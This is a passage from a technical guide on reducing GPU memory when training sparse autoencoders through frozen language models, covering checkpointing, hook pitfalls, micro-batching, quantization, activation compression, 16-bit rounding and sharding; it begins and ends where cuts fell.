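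"Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models" (Korthikanti et al., 2022) combined selective recomputation with sequence parallelism, which divides some of the remaining activations among GPUs by token position. Together the two methods reduced activation memory about fivefold and cut the time overhead of full recomputation by over 90%. Full recomputation would still have used only about half as much memory as the combination.

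FlashAttention already recomputes the attention weights inside its kernel, so recomputing them again through checkpointing saves little memory. Most of the remaining activation memory is in the MLP. The table shows the options for the sixteen layers after an SAE in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. The time column counts multiplications by the layers' weights.

| What the computer recomputes | Peak storage | Added to the training step |
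|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.1 GB | 0% |
| Output of SiLU | 12.4 GB | close to 0% |
| Whole layers, but only the first eight | 8.6 GB | 13%, or 9% with early stopping |
| The three large MLP tensors in every layer | 5.6 GB | 13% |
| Every layer in full | 2.1 GB | 25%, or 18% with early stopping |

Some selective methods save less in a frozen layer than in a trainable one. A blog post on checkpointing techniques (PyTorch, 2025) reports that recomputing only pointwise operations, which treat each number separately and take little compute, halves activation memory. In a trainable Llama layer, the tensors that low-compute operations can rebuild make up 44% of the storage by the earlier count, and they include the inputs to most of the matrices. A frozen layer doesn't store those inputs, so only the output of SiLU is left to recompute, which is 23% of the storage.

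The same applies to a method in Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, a benchmark in which AI agents search for more efficient ways to train language models. One agent worked on a model whose activation function is the square of ReLU. If $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $s = r^2$, the usual backward step stores $r$:

$$\bar z = 2r \odot \bar s .$$

The agent's version stores $s$ and recomputes $r$ as $\sqrt s$. This saves memory when the next matrix is trainable, because its weight gradient requires $s$ anyway and $r$ no longer has to be stored too. If the next matrix is frozen, the backward pass needs only one of $r$ and $s$, so storing $s$ instead of $r$ saves no memory.

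Current software lets users set such policies for individual operations. The selective setting in NVIDIA's *gradient checkpointing* guide keeps the results of attention, of communication between GPUs and of some matrix multiplications, and recomputes operations that take less compute. PyTorch lets users supply a function that sets whether each operation's output is saved, recomputed or moved to CPU memory. According to PyTorch, saving every output this way uses more memory than ordinary training, because it also saves tensors that the backward pass doesn't need. In a frozen Llama layer, a policy that keeps the layer's input and the outputs of attention and every matrix would still store 83% as much as using no checkpointing.

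### Moving checkpoints to CPU memory

The layer inputs don't have to stay on the GPU. The computer can copy each one to CPU memory during the forward pass and bring it back shortly before the backward pass reaches that layer. If the copying overlaps with the GPU's computation, it may add little time.

To estimate roughly which tensors are worth moving, suppose the connection between CPU and GPU carries 25 GB per second and an A100 runs at about half its peak of 312 trillion operations per second. With 8,192 tokens, one forward pass through a Llama-3.1-8B layer takes about 27 milliseconds. Copying the layer's 67 MB input takes about 3 milliseconds, so the copy can easily finish during the forward pass. Copying all 1 GB of the layer's activations would take 40 milliseconds, and the GPU would have to wait.

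Moving the inputs would reduce GPU storage from 2.1 GB to a little over 1 GB in this example, a small saving compared with the 16 GB of weights. Moving them is more useful for deeper models and longer texts. At 32,768 tokens, the 40 downstream layer inputs of the 70-billion-parameter model take 21 GB.

### Hooks that run twice

Checkpointing gives the right gradient only if a layer's second run, during the backward pass, repeats the first exactly. An unmodified frozen layer without dropout does this. But interpretability code often attaches hooks, which are functions that read or change activations while the model runs, and recomputation calls them again. If a hook behaves differently the second time, the backward pass combines the loss gradient from the first run with activations from the second.

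The earlier two-layer example shows the effect. There, $h = (3, 1)$ goes through a squaring function, and the correct gradient for the trained weight is 14. Add a hook that multiplies $h$ by a random mask. Suppose the mask is $(1, 1)$ in the forward pass and $(1, 0)$ in the recomputation. The output error is still 2, because it comes from the forward pass, but the recomputed vector is $(3, 0)$. The backward pass then gives

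$$\bar h = (12, 0), \qquad \bar x = W_1^\top \bar h = (12, 12), \qquad \bar\theta = u \cdot \bar x = 18 .$$

If the forward pass had also used the second mask, the correct gradient would have been 36. The result of 18 is therefore wrong for both masks.

PyTorch's documentation warns that such differences can cause an error or "silently incorrect gradients". The default check compares only the shapes, number formats and devices of the recomputed tensors, so it wouldn't detect the changed mask.

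PyTorch saves the state of the random number generators before a checkpointed section and restores it for the recomputation, so ordinary dropout drops the same entries both times. This covers the CPU and one other type of device. It can fail if a hook moves tensors to a new device, and it doesn't cover a generator that the hook creates. Users can switch it off to save time, which is safe for a frozen model with no random operations but not for one with random masks, as in SPD and VPD. The most reliable solution is to draw the mask before the forward pass and give it to the layer as an input, because PyTorch keeps a checkpointed section's inputs until the backward pass.

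Counters in hooks cause a related problem because recomputation adds extra calls. A hook might lower a mask's temperature at each call, apply an intervention only on every tenth call, or record how often a feature is active. *When Activation Checkpointing Calls a Stateful Quantizer Twice*, a 2026 post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes the same fault in a program that rounded activations to 8 bits. The program scaled each tensor using the largest values from earlier calls and then updated the scale. The recomputation therefore used a different scale from the forward pass and then updated the scale again.

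The training run didn't crash, but it had occasional bursts of very large gradients. One matrix had the same input in both runs but different outputs, which helped the developer find the cause. The developer then saved the scale used in the forward pass and had the recomputation read it without changing anything. The recomputed activations then matched the originals bit for bit at all ten steps tested, and abnormal gradient norms of 9–17 million fell to about 1 million. Recomputation caused only part of the problem, because the program also paired each rounded tensor with the wrong scale during the forward pass.

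A second fault in the same program arose because all layers shared one scale for attention. The forward pass visits layers from first to last, while recomputation visits them from last to first, so a layer could receive a value left by a different layer. Saving the shared value made the problem worse, and the program had to skip 18 of 20 updates. Once each layer had its own scale, it skipped none. A hook that shares one variable across several layers carries the same risk.

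Cached tensors can cause errors even when a hook uses no randomness or counter. Many interventions replace an activation with one saved from another text. If the program runs the model on a second text before the backward pass and overwrites the cache, the recomputation inserts the wrong activation. Interpretability code also often attaches hooks only for the forward pass. If the program removes them before the backward pass starts, the backward pass recomputes the layers without the intervention. The program should keep the hooks attached and their cached tensors unchanged until the backward pass has finished.

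A hook inside a layer runs again during recomputation. With early stopping, a hook on the layer's output may not, because recomputation can end before reaching it. A counter in the inner hook would then count twice per training step, and one in the output hook only once. Users can turn off early stopping in PyTorch.

The older, reentrant version also runs the first forward pass in no-grad mode, so a tensor that a hook collects inside a checkpointed section can't pass a gradient back. This affects losses like Braun and colleagues' squared errors at downstream layers if a hook collects the activations. Returning the activations as layer outputs fixes the problem, as does using the non-reentrant version, which also avoids the unnecessary embedding gradients described earlier.

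Gradient checkpointing can conflict with a language model's key-value cache, which stores keys and values from earlier tokens to speed up text generation. If a layer adds to this cache whenever it runs, recomputing the layer adds the same entries a second time. SAE training on complete texts doesn't need the cache, so the simplest fix is to turn it off.

Finally, checkpointing may not be active. Hugging Face's Transformers library applies it only in training mode, but researchers usually put a frozen model in evaluation mode to switch dropout off. A reply in the forum thread *Why are gradient_checkpointing and training bound?* discusses this problem and recommends the non-reentrant version for frozen models. Researchers can also use checkpointing without dropout by putting the model in training mode and setting its dropout rates to zero, or by wrapping the downstream layers in PyTorch's checkpoint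 function directly.

Comparing gradients on a small batch with and without checkpointing catches most of these mistakes. Hugging Face's developers adopted a similar test in *Fix gradient checkpointing for several models and improve test robustness*, after an earlier problem in which the recomputed forward pass may have lacked some of the original run's settings. Their tests check that gradients that are nonzero without checkpointing are also present with it, and that at least one layer runs more than once. They still found cases where one bias lost its gradient when dropout was on, and could not explain why. For an SAE, the comparison should use the real hooks, the same random seed and at least two consecutive training steps, because some counters go wrong only at the second step.

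### Splitting a batch into micro-batches

A program can also use gradient accumulation, which means splitting a batch into micro-batches, running a forward and backward pass on each, and adding up the SAE's gradients before the optimizer makes one update. This uses the same amount of text per update and the same number of multiplications as the full batch.

Splitting the 8,192 tokens of the Llama example into four micro-batches of 2,048 reduces the memory used by several items, including the logits and SAE features, which layer checkpointing doesn't affect.

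| Item | 8,192 tokens together | 2,048 tokens at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream activations, all stored | 16.1 GB | 4.0 GB |
| Downstream activations, per-layer checkpointing | 2.1 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Ordinary KL loss | 35.7 GB | 8.9 GB |
| One tensor of SAE features | 1.1 GB | 0.3 GB |

Using smaller micro-batches adds little time as long as each one keeps the GPU busy. An A100 can read about 2 TB of weights per second from its memory. Reading a 16-bit weight takes as long as using it for about 150 tokens at the GPU's peak computing speed. Micro-batches of a few thousand tokens are well above this threshold, so it makes sense to reduce the micro-batch size before turning on checkpointing, which always adds computation.

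The smallest practical micro-batch is one text, because tokens attend to earlier tokens in the same text and a program can't process two halves of it independently. For a single text of 8,192 tokens, checkpointing is the better way to reduce memory use.

Accumulation gives the full-batch gradient if the loss is a sum over tokens or texts with fixed weights. An average over tokens qualifies if the program divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch. A common mistake is to average the micro-batches' averages. If one micro-batch has 6,000 real tokens and another has 2,000, this gives each token in the smaller one three times as much weight. The KL term and the usual sparsity penalty are both sums over tokens, so they work with accumulation. Normalization in transformers also works because it treats each token separately. Batch normalization, which some image networks use, is an exception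 because it computes averages over the batch. Chen and colleagues gave its need for large batches as one reason to save memory by checkpointing.

Some SAEs apply their sparsity rule to the whole batch. BatchTopK, for example, keeps the largest feature values across all tokens, so the number of active features varies by token but averages $k$. Suppose $k = 2$ and a batch has two tokens, with feature values (9, 8, 7, 1) and (3, 2, 1, 0). The four largest values across the batch are 9, 8, 7 and 3, so the first token has three active features and the second has one. If each token is its own micro-batch, both have two. With thousands of tokens per micro-batch, the difference is probably small for most texts, but a micro-batch with unusually complex text would keep fewer features than it would under the full-batch rule.

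An exact solution requires little extra memory or computation. The program first runs the upstream layers and the SAE's encoder on the full batch and finds the smallest feature value that BatchTopK would keep. It then processes the micro-batches with that value as a fixed threshold. The selection rule has no gradient of its own, so the result matches the full batch, apart from ties. The program has to keep the SAE's inputs for the full batch, which take 67 MB in the Llama example, and run the encoder a second time, which adds about 2% to the multiplications in a training step.

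The same approach works for any loss that depends on a batch average in a nonlinear way. If $a_i$ is some quantity for token $i$, $\bar a$ is its average over $N$ tokens and the loss is $\varphi(\bar a)$, then

$$\nabla \varphi(\bar a) = \varphi'(\bar a)\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla a_i .$$

The program needs $\bar a$ for the full batch before it can weight the gradients correctly. For a penalty on how often each feature is active, computing $\bar a$ requires only an extra run of the encoder. If the loss divides the squared error by the variance of the activations, the program can compute the variance in advance, since it doesn't depend on the SAE. Averaging the ratios from separate micro-batches can give a very different result from using the full-batch variance. For example, two micro-batches with errors of 1 and 9 and variances of 2 and 90 have an average ratio of 0.30, while the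 ratio for the full batch is 0.11.

If a coefficient depends on the KL divergence itself, such as one that scales the KL term to the size of the squared error at every update, computing it exactly takes another forward pass through the downstream layers. Using the previous update's coefficient avoids that pass but changes the gradient slightly.

A researcher could update the SAE after each small batch instead of accumulating gradients. This saves the same amount of memory, but the gradients are noisier and the SAE receives more updates for the same text. It may require a different learning rate, and the resulting SAE can have different features even with the same loss function.

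## Lower precision for frozen weights and stored activations

With checkpointing and a chunked loss, the frozen weights take up more than half the memory in the Llama-3.1-8B example. Storing them in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 saves memory but changes the function the model computes. Storing activations in fewer bits can leave that function intact and change only the gradient.

### Storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits

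Quantization replaces each number with the nearest of a small set of levels. The simplest method divides a block of weights by a scale, chosen so that the largest weight lands on the top level, and rounds the results. With 4 bits and levels from −7 to 7, the block (0.70, −0.12, 0.33, 0.04) has a scale of 0.1 and becomes (7, −1, 3, 0), which stands for (0.7, −0.1, 0.3, 0). If the first weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1 and the other three weights would become zero. Shorter blocks limit this damage because a large weight affects only the weights in its own block.

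*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes models while storing their frozen weights in 4 bits. Its format, NF4, places its 16 levels to suit a normal distribution, which pretrained weights roughly follow. Each block of 64 weights has its own scale. In 32 bits, the scales would add 0.5 bits per weight, so QLoRA quantizes them too, which reduces the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight.

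The matrix products still run in 16 bits. When the forward pass reaches a matrix, the software expands it to 16 bits, multiplies, and discards the expanded copy. The backward pass expands the matrix again to compute $\bar x = \hat W^\top \bar y$, where $\hat W$ is the rounded matrix. The rounding happens once, before training, so backpropagation does not differentiate through it. Apart from 16-bit rounding error, backpropagation computes the exact gradient of the quantized model's loss.

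The table gives the size of the weights if the software quantizes the layers' matrices and keeps the input embeddings and the output matrix in 16 bits. The 8-bit column assumes one scale per matrix row.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 GB | 9.1 GB | 5.7 GB |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 141 GB | 73 GB | 40 GB |

In the 8B example, 4-bit weights reduce the memory for the training step from about 30 GB to 20 GB. Stored activations stay the same size because every layer still reads and writes 16-bit tensors. For an SAE in the middle of the 70B model, the 40 downstream layers still store 79 GB of activations for 8,192 tokens. Combining 4-bit weights with checkpointing brings the total to about 67 GB for an SAE with 65,536 features, which fits on one 80 GB GPU. The alternative is to split the weights across several devices.

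Fine-tuning measurements show the same split between weights and activations. LLaMA-7B takes about 5 GB in NF4, but Yang and colleagues measured a peak of 20.6 GiB on the busier of two GPUs when they fine-tuned it with QLoRA. Dettmers and colleagues found that the gradients for the adapters' inputs took 0.57 GB with a batch of one text. Quantizing the weights therefore helps most when batches are small.

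The extra running time also depends on the number of tokens in the batch. Expanding one of the 8B model's MLP matrices on an A100 should take about 1% as long as multiplying it by 8,192 tokens, but more than a third as long as multiplying it by 256 tokens.

### What a component trained in a quantized model describes

Dettmers and colleagues report that QLoRA matches 16-bit fine-tuning on benchmarks. This is weaker evidence for quantizing the weights in interpretability training, because fine-tuning can compensate for the rounding errors. An SAE is supposed to describe the original model, and the quantized model computes a different function.

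Li and colleagues give a precise version of this problem for low-rank adapters. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\kappa(\theta)$ for the quantized ones, they call the difference

$$e = \kappa(\theta) - \theta$$

the pointing defect. An adapter of rank $r$ can add any matrix of rank up to $r$ to the quantized weights. Their Proposition V.2 states that it can recover the original weights only if $e$ also has rank at most $r$. Rounding errors spread over all directions, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would normally have an error of rank 4,096, far above the rank of a typical adapter.

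Starting the adapter at the best low-rank approximation of $-e$ doesn't help much. In a 256 by 256 example with rank 8, Li and colleagues found that this reduced the size of the defect only from 5.65 to 5.22. Moving the largest rank-8 part of the matrix into the 16-bit adapter and quantizing only the remainder reduced it to 1.45. But that matrix had a dominant low-rank part, and neither method helped much for a random Gaussian matrix.

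The proposition applies directly to adapters trained around a fixed SAE. An SAE changes activations instead of weights, but it has an equivalent limitation. Even if it reconstructs every activation perfectly, the run with the SAE exactly matches the quantized model, which still differs from the original model.

### Choosing the target

The target probabilities can come from the quantized model or the original one. If they come from the quantized model, a perfect reconstruction has zero KL divergence, and the SAE learns to describe that model.

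With the original model's probabilities, a perfect reconstruction no longer gives the lowest loss. Let $q$ be the change that quantization causes in the final residual stream, and let $\delta$, $J$ and $F$ be the reconstruction error, the downstream derivatives and the output sensitivity, as before. For small changes,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, (J\delta + q)^\top F\, (J\delta + q) .$$

In one dimension with $J = F = 1$ and $q = 0.2$, a perfect reconstruction has a loss of 0.02 nats, while an error of $\delta = -0.2$ has a loss of zero. The original target therefore rewards the SAE for correcting the quantized layers. The SAE can correct only the part of $q$ that it can predict from the activation it receives, but even this partial correction can introduce features that belong to neither model. The quantized target seems better for an SAE trained entirely inside the quantized model.

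If the goal is to explain the original model, it may be better to quantize only the downstream layers. The SAE then trains on activations from the original upstream layers, and the quantized downstream layers run twice, once on the original activation and once on the reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction therefore has zero KL divergence, and quantization affects only the estimate of which reconstruction errors matter.

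The researcher can also save the original activations to disk and leave the upstream layers out of memory. For Llama-3.1-8B, the saved activations take 0.82 TB per 100 million tokens, and each text has to be stored whole because the later layers' attention needs it. The remaining 16-bit weights take 8.0 GB, not far above the 5.7 GB for the whole model in 4 bits, and they compute the same function as before. In the 70B model, the remaining weights would take about 70 GB in 16 bits and about 20 GB in 4 bits, so quantizing them is more useful there.

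### How well features survive quantization

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) provides the most direct measurements. Duan took SAEs trained on full-precision models, ran them on the original and quantized models using the same text, and correlated each feature's activity between the two. In the table, a feature survives if this correlation exceeds 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Perplexity change | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving | Perplexity change |
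|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71% | 27.7% | +18% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371% | 12.4% | +46% |

By this test, 8-bit weights look fairly safe, but 4-bit weights don't. Weakly active features were damaged most. At 6 bits in Gemma, 5% of the features in the lowest quarter by peak activity survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Rounding to 7 bits lowered Gemma's perplexity but damaged nearly a fifth of its features, so perplexity is a poor way to choose a precision for interpretability. The size of that contrast is uncertain, though, because the unquantized Gemma's perplexity was already very high for such a model, at 459 in this test and 46 with longer windows.

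The 4-bit results probably overstate the damage from NF4, because Duan used evenly spaced levels and one scale for each output channel, which covers hundreds or thousands of weights instead of NF4's 64. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) tested NF4 itself on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It computed steering vectors, which are average differences between activations on two contrasting sets of texts, separately at each precision. The cosine similarity with the 16-bit vector was 0.989–0.998 for 8-bit weights and 0.945–0.990 for NF4. But averaging over many texts cancels much of the rounding noise, so these vectors could survive even if individual features are unreliable on individual tokens. Similar vectors also don't guarantee a similar model, since NF4 reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on math word problems from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering.

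An SAE can also keep reconstructing activations well after its features' activity has changed. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, set half the weights in the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B to zero. SAEs from the original models reconstructed the pruned models' activations almost as well as SAEs trained on the pruned models. Duan found that zeroing only 16% of Gemma's weights, with a cruder selection rule, left 39% of features above the 0.9 threshold. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't establish that a feature responds to the same text in both models.

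Other internal measurements change less predictably. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that 4-bit storage raised the number of neurons with a strong effect on the prediction in Phi-2 and Qwen-3B but lowered it in Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes the use of interpretability tools on quantized models as still preliminary. It therefore makes sense to test an SAE trained in a quantized model by inserting it in the original model and measuring the KL divergence and feature activity there.

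### Storing activations in 8 bits or fewer

Activation compression runs the forward pass at normal precision, stores a compressed copy of each tensor, and expands the copy when the backward pass needs it. The model's predictions and the loss therefore stay the same. Quantizing the activations that the model itself uses can change both. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) rounded the inputs of all linear layers to 4 bits during the forward pass. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6–16% and accuracy on factual questions fell by 10–23%.

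Compressing stored activations affects the gradient instead. The computed gradient is unbiased if its average over random rounding equals the true gradient. In the earlier two-layer example, the backward pass through a squaring function uses the stored value $h = (3, 1)$, and the correct gradient for the trained weight is 14. Suppose the computer can store only even numbers and rounds each entry up or down with equal probability. The gradient is then 12, 4, 24 or 16, with an average of 14. The average is correct because the slope of the square, $2h$, is proportional to the stored value. With a cubing function, the slope would be $3h^2$. The first entry's square would average 10 instead of 9, so the gradient would be biased.

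Randomly rounding the stored activations of a frozen Llama layer leaves some bias in the gradients, because the backward steps of SiLU, normalization and softmax are nonlinear in their stored values. Only the gated product has a backward step that is linear in its stored values. The weight gradient of a trainable linear map would stay unbiased, but a frozen map has no weight gradient.

At 8 bits the bias is likely to be small. For the sixteen layers after the SAE in Llama-3.1-8B, storing the normalization inputs and the three large MLP tensors in 8 bits would reduce the total from 16.1 GB to about 9.4 GB. Yang and colleagues tested an existing 8-bit method, Mesa, on ViT-base with low-rank adapters. It reduced peak memory by 25%, but it also reduced training speed by 22% because the GPU has to compress and expand each tensor. Checkpointing whole layers would reduce the Llama total to 2.1 GB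 and keep the gradient exact, with a calculated 25% increase in time, so 8-bit storage seems hard to justify there.

Lower precision saves more memory but is less reliable. Yang and colleagues report that the 2-bit method ActNN reduced activation memory about twelvefold in convolutional image networks, but that training collapsed when they tried another adaptive method, GACT, on their transformers. Large outliers are one likely difficulty. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that the largest entry in a token's vector was often 7 to 47 times the typical size. If each token's entries are rounded to 4 bits with one shared scale, any entry smaller than a fourteenth of the largest becomes zero, which can erase most of the vector. In their experiments, which rounded activations in the forward pass, losing this signal harmed retrieval from the context far more than random noise of the same size.

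### Approximate derivatives

Yang and colleagues compress the slope of an activation function instead of its input. Their method, Approx-BP, leaves GELU and SiLU unchanged in the forward pass but replaces the slope in the backward pass with one of four constants. For SiLU these are approximately

$$\sigma'(x) \approx \begin{cases} 0 & x < -6.3 \\ -0.04 & -6.3 < x < 0 \\ 1.04 & 0 < x < 6.3 \\ 1 & x > 6.3 . \end{cases}$$

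Two bits per entry are enough to record which constant applies. The gradient is biased because the same input always gives the same error. The substitute slope is 1.04 at $x = 0.2$, where the true slope is 0.60, and −0.04 at $x = -0.2$, where the true slope is 0.40.

The method's convergence theorem shows what this bias can cost. With learning rate $\eta$, $T$ updates, lowest possible loss $\mathcal{L}^*$, and $\sigma^2$ as an upper limit on the mean squared gradient error, it gives

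$$\min_t \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t) \rVert^2 \le \frac{4\,(\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*)}{\eta T} + 6\sigma^2 .$$

Longer training shrinks the first term but not the second, so the theorem doesn't rule out training settling at a point where the true gradient isn't zero. For an SAE, this could mean learning different features.

The same paper also merges normalization's learned scale and shift into the following linear map. It stores the standardized vector, which the normalization and the linear map can both use to compute their gradients. The merged formula is exact apart from rounding. The table shows results for ViT-base with adapters on the queries and values.

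| Storage | Peak memory | Images per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,827 MiB | 288 | 90.3% |
| 8-bit GELU and LayerNorm (Mesa) | 2,853 MiB | 226 | 90.4% |
| 2-bit GELU slopes | 3,087 MiB | 289 | 90.3% |
| 2-bit GELU slopes and shared normalization | 2,717 MiB | 290 | 90.5% |

These savings carry over only partly to frozen layers. Yang and colleagues point out that a frozen linear map doesn't store its input, so the normalization has no stored input to share. In GPT-style models, the 2-bit slopes still reduce the storage for GELU from $8h$ to $h$ bytes per token, and for the whole frozen layer from $20h$ to $13h$.

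In a Llama layer, 2-bit slopes offer no advantage over an exact method. SiLU's output must still be stored for the gated product, so they reduce the total for the sixteen layers only from 16.1 GB to 12.8 GB. The fused kernel described earlier, which stores SiLU's input and recomputes its output, reaches 12.4 GB with the exact gradient. The two methods can't be combined, because SiLU's output can't be recomputed from 2-bit slopes. In the fine-tuning runs on LLaMA-7B, 2-bit slopes alone reduced peak memory by only 8%. Adding shared normalization raised the saving to 29%, but those runs had trainable adapters on every linear map.

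### Low-rank compression

A stored activation for $m$ tokens and width $n$ is an $m \times n$ matrix $A$. In *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) approximate $A$ as a product $UV$, where $U$ is $m \times k$ and $V$ is $k \times n$, which takes $(m+n)k$ numbers instead of $mn$. Their method, LoRAct, samples $k$ rows of $A$ to estimate its main directions and then projects $A$ onto them. The forward pass uses the original $A$, and the backward pass uses $UV$.

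In the LoRAct experiments on LLaMA2-7B, activation memory fell from 16.8 GB to 2.7 GB with $k = n/2$, and to 0.8 GB with $k = n/64$. The drop to 2.7 GB, which is most of the saving, must come mainly from checkpointing, which the LoRAct runs also used on the attention and MLP blocks. Each step had 16 texts of up to 256 tokens, or 4,096 tokens, and the model's width is also 4,096, so at $k = n/2$ the two low-rank factors contain as many numbers as the original matrix. Compression accounts for the further drop to 0.8 GB.

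Shi and colleagues don't report running times. With $k = n/8$ and one refinement step, the extra matrix products take about a tenth as much compute as a layer's forward pass. The method also needs matrix factorizations, which tend to run less efficiently on a GPU than matrix products.

The gradient is biased because the method discards the weaker directions of each activation. Accuracy on the MMLU benchmark stayed between 45.7% and 46.6% at every compression level, but the unmodified model already scored 45.9%, so this test could hardly detect a worse gradient. Perplexity on WikiText-2 was more sensitive. It was 5.11 before fine-tuning, 4.84 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.98 with $k = n/8$, but the stronger compression of $k = n/16$ raised it to 5.20, which is worse than before fine-tuning.

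Low-rank compression may be particularly risky for an output loss because it keeps the directions with the highest variance, which may not be the ones that matter to the output. The activations also become harder to compress as batches grow. Shi and colleagues needed about 10% of the dimensions to keep 90% of the sum of singular values with 2 or 4 texts in a batch, but about 50% with 32.

### Rounding in 16-bit gradients

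Even without any of these methods, a 16-bit backward pass isn't exact. In BF16, the usual format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 rounds to 1. Each layer adds a term to the running gradient in the residual stream. If sixteen layers each add 0.003 to an entry that starts at 1, the correct result is 1.048, but BF16 gives 1.

Terms are usually larger and vary in sign, so the rounding errors partly cancel. Sixteen layers require 32 additions, one for each attention and MLP block. If the rounding errors are independent, the typical total error is about 1.3% of the entry and grows with the square root of the number of layers. This error is probably small compared with the noise from choosing different texts for each batch.

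Keeping the running gradient in 32 bits removes this error. The gradient takes only 134 MB for 8,192 tokens, but PyTorch normally gives a gradient the same precision as its activation. The simple solution is to keep the whole residual stream in 32 bits, which raises the stored activations from 16.1 to 18.3 GB.

The older FP16 format has smaller rounding errors than BF16 but a narrower range, and positive numbers below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ become zero. Averaging the loss over 8,192 tokens can turn a gradient of 0.0001 into $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$, which rounds to zero. Programs that use FP16 therefore multiply the loss by a large constant before the backward pass and divide the resulting gradients by it afterwards. BF16 has almost the same range as 32-bit numbers, so this scaling is unnecessary.

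Some calculations should stay in 32 bits even when the rest of the model uses 16:

- **Logits and KL divergence.** BF16 logits between 16 and 32 have steps of 0.125. Rounding the original and altered logits independently adds roughly 0.001 nats to the KL divergence, which matters once the SAE is accurate. Converting BF16 logits to 32 bits afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits, so the output matrix product should produce 32-bit results directly. This is affordable with a chunked loss. The sums over the vocabulary also need 32 bits, or many small probabilities would vanish when added to a large total.
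- **Normalization.** The mean of squares adds thousands of terms and has the same problem. In FP16, the square of any entry above 256 also exceeds the largest number the format can hold.
- **The SAE's weights and optimizer state.** In BF16, an update smaller than about 0.2% of a weight always rounds away. With a small learning rate, many weights would stop changing even though their gradients are correct.

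## Splitting the frozen model across devices

A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB in 16-bit precision, too much for one 80 GB GPU. Quantization can make it fit, but it changes the function the model computes. Sharding stores different parts of the weights on different devices without changing the function, so the trained component is the same apart from rounding. Sharding requires communication between devices, and only some forms of it also reduce the memory for downstream activations.

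### Gathering one layer at a time

In ordinary data parallelism, every device holds the whole model and runs it on different texts. Fully sharded data parallelism also gives each device its own texts, but with eight devices each one permanently stores only an eighth of every layer. PyTorch calls its version FSDP, and the DeepSpeed library calls its version ZeRO stage 3. With an SAE after layer 40 of an 80-layer model, a training step works like this:

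1. Before a layer runs, the devices send each other their slices of it, so that each one briefly has the complete layer. This exchange is called an all-gather.
2. Each device runs the layer on its own tokens and then discards the seven eighths it doesn't own.
3. The devices repeat this for every layer, and go through layers 41 to 80 twice, once for the original run and once for the run with the SAE.
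4. In the backward pass they gather layer 80 again, because the VJP through a linear map, $W^\top \bar y$, uses the weights. They compute the gradient for the layer's input, discard the layer and move down.
5. The backward pass stops at the SAE, so the devices don't gather the first 40 layers again.

A complete layer of Llama-3.1-70B takes 1.7 GB. The software usually gathers the next layer while the current one is running, so each device needs room for about two complete layers. This assumes the researcher has made each layer its own group of weights. According to PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024), each call to the function creates one group, and the devices gather a whole group at once. If the researcher calls it only on the full model, and not on each layer first, every device gathers all 140 GB together.

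### What freezing removes

*ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 bytes for each weight trained with Adam in mixed precision: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a 32-bit copy of the weight and the optimizer's two running averages. Training 70 billion weights split across eight devices therefore takes 140 GB per device, which matches the figure in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). If the weights are frozen, each needs only the 2 bytes for the weight itself, or 17.5 GB per device.

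ZeRO's first two stages split only the optimizer state and the gradients. A frozen model has neither, so these stages don't reduce the memory it needs. *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models* (2026) trained a small module through a frozen Llama-3.1-8B with ZeRO stage 2 on eight 48 GB GPUs. Every GPU still held the whole frozen model, which takes about 16 GB in 16-bit precision.

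Freezing also reduces communication between devices. Under stage 3, each training step for a trainable model transfers the equivalent of the model's size three times: once to gather the weights for the forward pass, once to gather them again for the backward pass, and once to sum the weight gradients and give each device its slice of the result. A frozen model needs only the two gathers.

Ordinary data parallelism keeps a full copy of the frozen model on every device and sends nothing for the frozen weights, so all of the weight gathering in stage 3 is extra communication. *ZeRO* describes stage 3 as needing 1.5 times the communication of ordinary data parallelism, but that ratio doesn't apply here because it assumes that ordinary data parallelism sends the equivalent of two model sizes to average the gradients.

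### Activations per token stay the same

Sharding the weights doesn't shrink the activations that each device stores for its own tokens. With an SAE in the middle of Llama-3.1-70B, the activations of the 40 downstream layers take 9.7 MB per token, or 79 GB for 8,192 tokens on each device. Sharding across eight devices reduces the weights on each from 140 to 17.5 GB, but each device still needs about 97 GB before counting the gathered layers or the SAE.

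Activation memory does fall if the researcher divides the same 8,192 tokens among the devices. Each device then processes 1,024 tokens and stores 9.9 GB of activations. This saving comes from processing less text at once, so a single device could get it with micro-batches. It isn't available for a single text of 8,192 tokens, because FSDP gives each text to one device. In that case, per-layer checkpointing is the simplest remedy.

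Losses and sparsity rules that depend on the whole batch need the same care with several devices as with micro-batches.

### How much data the devices exchange

Let $d$ be the fraction of the layers that come after the SAE. The devices gather the upstream layers once and the downstream layers three times, so the volume, in multiples of the model's size, is

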